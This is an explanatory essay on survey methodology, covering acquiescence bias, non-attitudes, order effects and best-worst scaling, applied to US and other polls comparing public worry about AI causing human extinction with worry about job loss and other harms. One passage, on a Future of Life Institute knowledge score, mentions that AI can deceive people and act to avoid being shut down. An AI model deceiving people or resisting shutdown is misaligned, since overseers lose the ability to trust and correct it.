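Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, perhaps out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described a split-ballot experiment in 1981 that showed this. They asked half their respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They gave the other half the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed. The two figures add to 117%, so at least about 17% of people would have agreed with either version.

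Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts found in 2023 that acquiescence had inflated estimates of conspiracy beliefs and political misperceptions in the United States and China by up to 50%. It would be a mistake to cut the 70% by the same proportion. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and a share *t* of the rest truly agrees. Then

$$\text{observed} = a + (1-a)\,t \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\text{observed} - a}{1-a}$$

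If 20% of people hold a belief and *a*, the share of everyone else who agree with it anyway, is 12.5%, a poll will show 30% agreement, one and a half times the true figure. With the same *a*, a poll showing 70% agreement would mean that about 66% hold the belief. Acquiescence distorts the figures for rare beliefs most because more people don't hold them and could wrongly be counted as agreeing.

Here is what various values of *a* would do to the three agree-or-disagree results:

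| Share who agree with anything | AI Policy Institute (70% observed) | Rethink Priorities (59%) | YouGov (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 54% | 50% |
| 17% | 64% | 51% | 46% |
| 24% | 61% | 46% | 41% |
| 40% | 50% | 32% | 25% |

The 17% comes from the crime experiment. The 24% is a rough upper limit from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which asked about several statements expressing worry about AI and one expressing a lack of it. In that one, respondents were asked whether they agreed that they didn't care if AI had generated what they were reading or watching, and 24% did. That group would include anyone who agreed with everything as well as people who really didn't care, so the share who agreed automatically in that sample was probably well below 24%.

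The institute's majority would survive any plausible amount of acquiescence, but the other two might not. If 18% of the Rethink Priorities sample would agree with any statement, agreement among everyone else falls to half. For YouGov, 10% is enough. The claim that more people agree than disagree is much safer. To cancel out that lead, people who agree with everything would have to make up the whole gap between the two answers, which is 33% of the sample for Rethink Priorities and 37% for YouGov.

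Many Americans reject some worried statements about AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and only 39.7% agreed at least somewhat that using it in science would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

The formula assumes that *a* is the same for every statement. People probably agree automatically more often when they don't know what they think, and most know how they feel about reading something a machine wrote. The ceiling could therefore be too low for a statement about extinction.

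### Writing around acquiescence

The simplest check is to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority." Under the same assumptions, *a* is the share who agree with the reversed version minus the share who disagree with the original. If 25% agreed with the reversed version and 11% disagreed with the original, *a* would be 14% and the corrected figure about 65%. But negative sentences are easy to misread, and a respondent who misses the "not" will look like one who agrees with everything.

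Pollsters can instead offer two opposed statements and ask which is closer to the respondent's view. Pew's guide to writing questions describes an experiment in which 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace. When Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative, only 33% chose military strength. Automatic agreement alone can't explain so large a drop, so seeing the alternative probably also reminded people that they preferred it.

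For AI, the difference can be much smaller. *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used both formats with the same 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose between human control and letting AI run more independently for the sake of speed and scale, 77% chose human control and 11% chose the alternative. Asked simply whether humanity must remain in control, 83% agreed and 4% disagreed. Support for human control therefore doesn't depend much on the format, at least against that alternative.

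Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The description of the ban differed by only a few words between the two questions.

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that in September 2023 voters preferred addressing "powerful unknown threats" over "weaker known near term threats" by 46% to 22%. The wording also gave people a reason to choose the first option, because it called those threats powerful and the others weaker.

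A third remedy is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with item-specific answers, which describe the thing being measured. A pollster could ask how high a priority reducing extinction risk should be, with answers from "top priority" to "not a priority". Respondents can't automatically agree with such a question, and their answers separate those who want urgent action from those who merely don't object. Willem Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of answers in European survey experiments in 2010 and found that item-specific answers generally measured opinions better.

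### Whether people have an opinion to report

Philip Converse raised a more fundamental doubt about polls in 1964 by comparing the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews two years apart. On a typical policy question, about thirteen in twenty took the same side both times, when ten would have done so by chance. He concluded that many had no real opinion and had made up an answer on the spot, which he later called a non-attitude. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist.

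Some people who agree that extinction risk from AI should be a priority probably have no settled opinion on it, and this was especially likely in 2023. In its April poll that year, Rethink Priorities called the topic complicated and likely new to most respondents, and said more work was needed to make sure its questions were eliciting "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

The usual reply is that similar results recur across pollsters and parties. In all three US polls, more than half of respondents agreed with the statement, and in the institute's poll Democrats and Republicans were within three points of each other on the question about a threat to humanity's existence. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, a UK government study from October 2023, found that agreement across nine countries ranged from 40% in Germany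 to 56% in South Korea, and that no more than 13% disagreed in any of them. Those who agreed were not a majority in every country, and in Germany at least 47% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Recurring results do rule out purely random answers. People without an opinion who answered at random would disagree as often as they agreed. Only 11% of the institute's voters disagreed, so at most 22% could have answered at random, and at least 59% must have agreed for some other reason.

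The sentence itself could still explain why the polls get consistent answers. In 1992, John Zaller argued that people often construct answers from whatever is on their mind at the moment. A sentence that mentions extinction and nuclear war will bring much the same thoughts to mind in every poll, so the answers could be consistent even if few people had an opinion beforehand. In YouGov's June poll, 25% agreed strongly and 30% somewhat, and this weak agreement fits the explanation. By comparison, when the Future of Life Institute asked about keeping humanity in control, 67% agreed strongly and 16% somewhat.

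Other evidence suggests the answers at least partly reflect real opinions. In April 2023, YouGov repeated its questions with less leading wording. Support for a pause on AI development fell from 69% to 58%, but concern about AI ending the human race stayed at 46%. Rethink Priorities found that people who gave extinction within 50 years a higher probability were also more likely to support a pause, a pattern that random answers wouldn't produce.

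The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored high on AI knowledge were more likely to see the risks of very advanced AI as good reasons not to develop it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry came only from ignorance. But people scored higher if they knew that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knows those two things has already heard some of the case for worrying, so the link between knowledge and worry is partly built into the score.

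YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If people were answering at random, the share wouldn't have risen in only one group. Liberals may have thought more about the risk or followed politicians and commentators they trust. Either way, the agreement between left and right in 2023 may not hold for the extinction statement today.

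## Rating each threat on its own: how worried and how likely

A pollster can also name a threat and ask how worried people are about it, or how likely they think it is. If the poll covers several threats, respondents rate each one separately, so they can be very worried about all of them without saying which is worst. The ranking comes later, when someone puts the percentages in order.

In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 US adults about each threat separately. According to Reuters' story in BusinessWorld, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" and 77% about its use to stir up political chaos. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 67% were worried about uncontrollable consequences and 61% about electricity use. It also reports that 58% feared AI could risk the future of humankind,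 while 20% disagreed.

The 13-point lead of jobs over the future of humankind is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about two points. But it only shows that more people worry about jobs, not how strongly they worry. Someone who is terrified for humankind and mildly concerned about jobs counts once in each total. Since 71% worried about jobs and 58% about humankind, at least 29% must have worried about both, and as many as 58% could have. The percentages don't show which of the two worried those people more. If the percentages were a ranking, they would also mean that Americans worry slightly more about AI's electricity use than about the future of humankind, and it's hard to believe that many would say so if asked to compare the two.

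The wording differed too. It's hard to be unconcerned about *too many* people losing their work for good, because "too many" already implies that something is wrong. "Could risk the future of humankind" is vaguer and doesn't have to mean extinction. Government Technology writes that 20% "disagreed", so the humankind item may have been an agree-or-disagree statement. If it was, people's tendency to agree with statements put to them could have raised the 58%.

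### Whether to count the "somewhat" concerned

Headlines usually add together the people who are "very" and "somewhat" concerned. YouGov publishes the two separately, along with the share who weren't sure. Here are five of the sixteen outcomes in its spring 2026 survey, with a last column that leaves out the unsure:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Not sure | Total among those with an opinion |
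|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 18% | 81% | 12% | 92% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 18% | 74% | 15% | 87% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 76% | 8% | 84% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 28% | 65% | 19% | 80% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% | 45% | 18% | 54% |

If only people who are "very concerned" are counted, propaganda is clearly a bigger worry than job replacement, leading by 11 points. If everyone who is concerned is counted, jobs lead by two points, which could be chance, and rise from eleventh to eighth among the fifteen items in YouGov's main list. But nearly twice as many people were unsure about propaganda as about jobs, and excluding the unsure puts propaganda ahead again. Each method is defensible, so a pollster who hasn't chosen one in advance can pick the order after seeing the results.

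Extinction ranks last on every measure, but the gap varies. Two and a half times as many people were very concerned about job loss as about extinction, but the ratio is only 1.7 counting everyone who was concerned.

YouGov also asked about extinction separately from the fifteen main items, at the end of the published list, after several questions about AI consciousness and one about trusting AI with deadly force. It did not publish 55 other questions, so readers can't tell what else respondents had been thinking about by then. Each respondent rated a random ten of the fifteen main items, so only about 730 people rated jobs, and the margin of error for that item is closer to five points than to the 3.8 YouGov gives for the whole survey.

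### How YouGov redesigned its extinction poll

YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in early April 2023, in a three-question poll of 20,810 adults. It began by asking how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. It then asked about a pause in AI development, mentioning technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", before asking about extinction. After critics commented on the poll in the media and on social media, YouGov ran another poll later that month, of 1,000 adult citizens.

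The new questionnaire first asked how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about AI and eight other possible causes. YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only those who didn't call this impossible how concerned they were. It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions about extinction.

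In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In the second, the shares were 18% and 28%, so the total was 46% both times. The 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity were not asked how concerned they were, but YouGov still counted them when calculating these percentages. Without them, the total would have been 51%.

The match makes it unlikely that the phrase about profound risks produced the original result. Individual changes may still have mattered, because YouGov made them all at once and some may have cancelled each other out. For instance, thinking about likelihood first could make people more sceptical, while thinking about the end of the world for a few minutes could make them gloomier.

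AI, at 46%, ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction. About two-thirds of respondents (66%) were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. Below it were an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). One in ten people were concerned about all nine. Some of them presumably worry about most things, but others may have given the same answer to every item to finish quickly, which pollsters call straightlining. "At least somewhat concerned" isn't a very demanding test if a quarter of the public meets it for an alien invasion.

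Asking about several causes also helps when comparing groups. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't simply more likely to say they were concerned about everything. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI (60% and 30%), but the age gap was about as big for asteroids and aliens, so it may have little to do with AI.

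### Order effects

Earlier questions in a survey can make people's later answers more similar to their earlier ones or more different, and may have shaped both Pew's open-ended results and the AI Policy Institute's 70%. Pew's guide to writing questions gives an example of each effect. In December 2008, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when Pew had just asked about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it hadn't. In 2003, 45% supported legal agreements for gay couples straight after a question about gay marriage, compared with 37% without that question, presumably because the agreements looked like a compromise.

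After a question about deepfakes, extinction might seem more plausible because the respondent is already thinking about what AI can do wrong, or it might seem far-fetched compared with something that has already happened. Pollsters often randomize the order of a list's items for each person. This keeps any one item from always benefiting from its position, but each person's answers still depend on the order they saw.

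YouGov's question about a six-month pause may show an order effect. The original wording got 69% support in the first poll. In the second, YouGov gave it to a random third of the sample, and 61% were in favour. Another third saw a plain version that didn't mention the technology leaders (57%), and the rest saw one that added the critics' arguments (60%). With about 330 people in each group, differences of four points or less could be due to chance. Support for the original wording fell by eight points, so changes in wording can't explain most of the fall from 69%.

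Support for a pause may have been lower in the second poll because the question now came after the ones about extinction. AI may have seemed less urgent to people who had just considered nuclear war, although a series of questions about the end of humanity would be expected to make a pause more popular. The order may also have had no effect. The first poll took place while the technology leaders' letter was still in the news, and the second had a slightly different target population.

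Naming a cause can also raise concern, because it gives people something to picture. Early in the second poll, before any cause came up, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. When the poll then asked about nuclear weapons ending it, 66% were concerned, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about humanity ending. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it.

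The same may be true of AI. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would, though AI is itself a technology. That gap could be chance, but the difference was larger in Britain. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in 2024 to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov offered a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI, even though they seem to have chosen only about two causes each. Climate change was chosen less often from the list, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% picking it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

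### Worry about extinction since 2023

YouGov has kept asking about the end of the human race, and the overall figures so far show a dip and a recovery more than a steady rise:

| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (second poll) | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The figures for March and June 2025 come from YouGov (2025). Fear of extinction rose by eight points in the year after March 2025, but this only returned it to its 2023 level, so the trend depends on where the series starts.

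Warnings about extinction were in the news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety teams, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

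That total of 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's in the spring, probably more because of the questions' wording than because of the warnings. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, while 18% of YouGov's weren't sure, and excluding both groups narrows the gap to about 20 points. In YouGov's newest figures, also from September, neither liberals (61%) nor conservatives (44%) came near 73%. That comparison is weaker evidence if YouGov finished its interviews before the warnings spread, or if people in the political centre were far more worried than those on either side.

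### How likely people think extinction is

Polls on the likelihood of extinction disagree even more than polls on worry. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers one by Public First, a London polling firm, for *Politico* in mid-September 2026. Of its 2,064 respondents, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. Here are those results next to some others:

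| Survey | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely | 27% (of voters) |
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | At least somewhat likely | 53% |
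| Public First for *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 63% |

Some of the spread may come from changes in opinion between 2023 and 2026, but the questions also differ. Only the two lowest figures come from questions with a deadline. Without one, respondents can count anything that might happen, however far in the future. The highest figure is for "risk", which isn't the same as likelihood. A doctor might call a 5% chance of dying in surgery a significant risk without thinking the patient is likely to die. Someone who puts extinction at 5% could be among the 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain" in the *Politico* poll and still honestly tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely.

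Asking for a number avoids this. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median about 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. Two months earlier, when the question covered shorter periods and offered answers in words, about 66% had called extinction "not at all likely". Many people evidently use that phrase for a small but nonzero chance, although the longer period in June must also have raised some answers.

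Three such different averages can come from one set of answers. Suppose nine people give these estimates:

$$1\%,\ 1\%,\ 1\%,\ 5\%,\ 15\%,\ 30\%,\ 40\%,\ 60\%,\ 80\%$$

The mode, or most common answer, is 1%. The median, or middle answer, is 15%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is 233 / 9, or about 26%. One newspaper could use the mean to report that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction, and another could use the mode to report that the typical answer is one in a hundred. Yet only four of the nine people answered above 26%, and only three answered 1%. If the most pessimistic person went from 80% to 98%, the mean would rise by two points, but the median and mode wouldn't change.

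The median is the safest of the three for describing a typical person, but the best summary is the full distribution, as Rethink Priorities recommends. No average can show that, in the example, a third of the people think extinction is very unlikely while two people think it more likely than not.

These numbers are somewhat suspect. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that some people answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. If one in ten did so here, they alone would account for five points of the 26% mean. Small probabilities are also hard to express on a scale from 0 to 100. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, showed respondents the odds of some rare events before asking about extinction, the median estimate fell from a few percent to less than one in a million. A poll can therefore establish that many people don't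 rule out extinction from AI, but not that the public puts the chance at 15% in the sense that a forecaster would.

### Why worry and likelihood come apart

In YouGov's 2023 list of nine causes, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may accept the idea or even look forward to it. AI ranked seventh of the nine for likelihood, at 44%, but fifth for concern.

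Worry about job loss also doesn't seem to closely follow how likely people think it is. YouGov found that the share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Over the same period, the share concerned about losing their own job or some of their hours barely changed, going from 34% to 35%.

Worry ratings are hard to interpret partly because they combine how likely a threat seems with how bad it would be. Rethink Priorities pointed out in April 2023 that people could also take "concerned" to mean how anxious they feel. A calm person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could choose "very concerned" because it would be so bad, or "not at all concerned" because they feel no anxiety.

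To separate these, Rethink Priorities asked one question about likelihood and another about how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. So 28% worried at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects of any kind, including job loss, while in the same month 46% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. The samples came from different sources, but a gap this large suggests that many of the 46% were judging the idea of extinction rather than worrying about it day to day.

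People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry about it in daily life. This link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities suggests that job loss and similar harms are easier to imagine, or that people worry more about threats they can respond to, for example by retraining. It also offers a simpler explanation, which may well be right. A question about harm in general covers every kind of concern, so it was bound to predict worry better than a question about only one.

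Embarrassment could also lead people to understate the risk. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, but 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden a belief they thought would make them look unhinged, but they may just as easily have misjudged what others believe.

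### Sixteen concerns on one scale

Few studies measure concern about jobs and concern about advanced AI on the same scale. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes one from October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychology studies and makes tools for better reasoning. The 403 US participants rated 16 concerns about AI, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), and the researchers ranked the concerns by mean score.

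Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job elimination was fourth, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, was thirteenth. The list had no separate item for extinction, so the rank of superintelligence is only a loose guide to how extinction would rank. Half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of superintelligence, which mentioned potential harm to humanity. The other half also read a longer description that concluded with the possible end of all life on earth.

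Ranks also make the differences look bigger than they were. Fifteen of the 16 concerns had a mean above 2, "somewhat concerned", and only AI suffering fell below it. The top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, but many adjacent concerns had overlapping confidence intervals, and the interval for job loss overlapped with that of at least one of the top three. The ranks also depend on which concerns were listed. The list left out the effects of data centres on local communities, for example. If that had worried people more than job loss, job loss would have dropped from fourth to fifth even though people were just as worried about it.

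Participants who were worried about one thing tended to be worried about the rest. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Travis M. interprets this factor as an overall level of concern about AI, though some of it may just be a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Much of the variation in ratings therefore reflects general worry about AI or this habit, and a ranking of threats has to be based on the rest.

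The longer descriptions, with their frightening examples, raised the average score by 0.14 points out of 4, which wasn't statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail is unlikely to skew such studies much. That seems a little too confident. If a rise of 0.14 isn't significant, the margin of error must be larger than 0.14, so the true effect could be 0.28 or more. The 0.14 is also an average over all the concerns, so the longer description of superintelligence could have had a larger effect than the one about low-quality content.

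The sample is another reason for caution, because participants came from Positly, an online recruitment platform, and the report describes no weighting to match the US population. About three-quarters said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI, and only one person claimed to know nothing. Fourth place for jobs is a reasonable finding about these 403 people, but the public's ratings might well put jobs a few places higher or lower.

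### Whether talk of extinction displaces other worries

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks.

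Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

Separate ratings suit this question because they let concern about one threat rise without concern about another falling. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked people to rank the threats, extinction could have moved up only by moving another threat down. The headlines might then have seemed to distract people from other threats when they had only added a worry.

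YouGov's surveys fit the result. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, and the shares of people very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points. People may have become more negative about AI in general. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines. Months of news coverage could have a different effect, as could competition for newspaper space or legislative time, where one subject can displace another.

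## Making people choose between threats

If someone rates every threat as very worrying, the pollster can't tell which one worries them most. Pollsters can address this by letting people pick only some of the threats on a list. The results then depend on how many threats people can pick and which threats are on the list.

### One vote, three votes or a budget

The simplest approach is to ask people for their one top concern. This is quick, but it records only each person's first choice. Asking for the top three records more, but the percentages look bigger even if opinion is the same, because they can add up to 300%. A useful baseline is the share each item would get if people chose at random, which is the number of picks divided by the number of items. On a six-item list, that is about 17% for one pick and 50% for three, so if 40% of people put a threat in their top three, they picked it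 less often than they would have by chance.

Until June 2025, YouGov's tracker, *Most important issues facing the US*, asked people to rate each issue's importance, then choose the most important from those they had rated equally. YouGov now shows everyone the whole list, so a trend that crosses that date mixes two formats. One option is now called "Jobs and the economy", which is an obvious choice for people worried about AI taking jobs, but people worried about extinction have no equally obvious option.

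In a budget question, people divide 100 points, or an imaginary sum of money, among the threats. Their answers show how much more important they consider one threat than another, as well as the order. For example, one person might give jobs 90 points and extinction 10, while another splits them 51 to 49. Points are a safer measure than money because retraining millions of workers costs far more than funding some safety research, so a person could consider extinction more important and still give it less money.

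Pollsters can also ask what people would give up to reduce the risk from AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. Supporting a delay commits people to more than agreeing with the extinction statement does, because they accept a longer wait for advanced AI in exchange for the lower risk. But these answers don't show that people rank extinction above job loss, since anyone afraid of losing their job to AI has another reason to support a delay.

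In the same survey, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. Respondents could not say that the government would get it about right, so the two shares add up to 100%. The Minderoo Foundation (2026), an Australian philanthropic organisation, also removed a balanced option from one of its questions, and 69% then chose strict rules over minimal ones. Forced choices like these show which way people lean, but some may lean only slightly.

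### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling asks people to make several small choices instead of one big one. Adam Finn and Jordan Louviere used it in 1992 to see how public concern about food safety compared with concern about other issues. The pollster shows a few threats at a time, usually four or five, and the respondent picks the most worrying and the least worrying. The next screen has a different combination. A good design shows every threat equally often and pairs it equally often with each of the others. Each threat's score is

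$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked most} - \text{times picked least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

which runs from −1, if people always pick it as the least worrying, to 1, if they always pick it as the most worrying.

Suppose a poll covers job loss, extinction, scams, deepfakes and loss of privacy. Five screens of four threats are enough, each leaving out a different one, so that each threat appears four times. A woman who ranks them, from most to least worrying, as jobs, scams, deepfakes, privacy and extinction will pick jobs as the most worrying on the four screens where it appears, and scams on the fifth. She will pick extinction as the least worrying four times and privacy once. Her score for jobs is (4 − 0) / 4 = 1, and her score for extinction is (0 − 4) / 4 = −1. Scams score 0.25, privacy scores −0.25, and deepfakes, which she never picks, score 0.

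Now take 100 invented people. Extinction worries 35 of them most, followed by jobs, scams, deepfakes and privacy. The other 65 all put extinction last and privacy second to last, but differ about the rest: 30 have the order jobs, scams, deepfakes, 20 have scams, jobs, deepfakes, and 15 have deepfakes, jobs, scams. If they all answer consistently, three formats give these results:

| Threat | One top concern | In the top three | Picked most (of 400) | Picked least (of 400) | Score |
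|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 30% | 100% | 190 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Scams | 20% | 100% | 110 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Deepfakes | 15% | 65% | 60 | 35 | 0.06 |
| Extinction | 35% | 35% | 140 | 260 | −0.30 |
| Loss of privacy | 0% | 0% | 0 | 205 | −0.51 |

Extinction leads when people name one top concern, but comes fourth both when they name three and on the best-worst score, even though their opinions are the same each time. Real opinion on extinction may be similarly divided, since people's estimates of its likelihood varied widely in the Rethink Priorities poll. A pollster should therefore publish the "most" and "least" counts as well as the score, because a threat can score −0.30 whether it terrifies a third of the public or nobody finds it especially worrying.

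The main advantage of best-worst scaling over ratings is that nobody can mark everything as very worrying. Each person picks exactly as many "mosts" as "leasts", which removes the single factor behind about half of the variation in Clearer Thinking's ratings.

For the same reason, the method can't show how worried people are. The scores always add up to zero when every threat appears equally often, so a very worried public and an unconcerned one could produce identical results. The survey therefore also needs at least one ordinary question about worry. The method also takes time, because showing 16 concerns three times each, four to a screen, takes 12 screens.

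When a survey question shows only two items, picking one as the bigger concern also marks the other as the smaller. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, used such choices in research on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. People chose utility costs as the bigger concern 64% of the time and the other item 36% of the time, so utility costs score 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28. An item of average concern would be chosen half the time, so 64% is less striking here than it would be as a share of the public.

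### What Anthropic's 64% measures

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a US survey in June. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Job loss also ranked first in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

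Respondents could name as many fears as they liked, so this result did not come from a forced choice. They went through a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that personally concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried" or any of the three points above it. The 64% is therefore the share with at least some worry about job loss, and it doesn't show how many people worried about it more than any other harm.

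The question about hopes limited people to their top three from a list of 17, while the question about fears had no limit. Curing diseases such as cancer was among the top three hopes for 48% of people. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Choosing three of 17 hopes gives an average of about 18% per hope. The 20 fears averaged at least 31%, since the three highest were 64%, 56% and 52% and none of the others was below 27%. This means that people worried about at least six of the harms on average. We therefore can't conclude from the 64% for job loss and the 48% for cures that the fear outweighs the hope.

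The item closest to extinction came last on Anthropic's list. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* describes it as a rogue AI destroying civilisation and puts its share at 27%. This is narrower than the end of the human race, which concerned 45% in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, because it leaves out people using AI to kill. Anthropic listed terrorism separately. Some people who expect AI to end in disaster may have flagged terrorism but not the rogue AI, and others will have flagged both, so the share afraid of at least one is above 27%.

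Job loss led extinction by 37 points in Anthropic's survey and 31 in YouGov's. The figures for both threats were lower in Anthropic's survey, perhaps because people had to flag a harm as a personal concern as well as rate it. The word "personally" might favour job loss, but it probably doesn't explain most of the lead, because YouGov found a similar one without asking about personal concern.

Anthropic's interest in the results is less clear than most sponsors'. A company that sells AI might prefer people not to fear it, but Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and the announcement of the results also promotes the company's own policy proposals on safety testing and job displacement. Anthropic chose the 20 harms and the threshold for counting someone as worried. Those choices can still affect the results even though YouGov did the fieldwork and the sample is large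 enough to reduce the margin of error to 0.6 points.

### When electricity came ahead of job loss

In *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, Draeger (February 2026) reported that more respondents named higher electricity costs (29%) or blackouts (24%) as their biggest concern than named job loss "as AI improves" (21%).

The figures come from a poll of 2,093 US adults that Public First conducted for *Politico* on 16–19 January. Respondents chose the main drawback of building data centres in the United States (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). Electricity was an obvious answer because data centres use a great deal of it. Respondents couldn't choose extinction because it wasn't a drawback of construction.

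Even the 21% for job loss is hard to interpret. Some respondents may have been thinking of work that the AI run in data centres could replace, and others of local employers that might close or move. Supporters of data centres gave job creation as one of their main reasons for building them. Job losses ranked first among people aged 18 to 24, at 30%.

The respondents also seem to have been able to choose more than one drawback. Viral Trends Report (2026), a blog that reposted *Politico*'s article, adds that 23% chose the cost to taxpayers, which brings the four shares to 97%. If each person had chosen only one drawback, just 3% would have been left for noise, damage to the environment and everyone who wasn't sure. That is hard to believe, so "biggest concern" is probably a mistake, like "as AI improves". The poll does show that more people associated data centres with higher bills than with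 lost jobs.

Other polls on the same subject got different orders with different lists:

- Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, published a poll of 1,463 voters in August. When they chose one concern from six, 37% chose electricity costs and 21% the demand on the grid.
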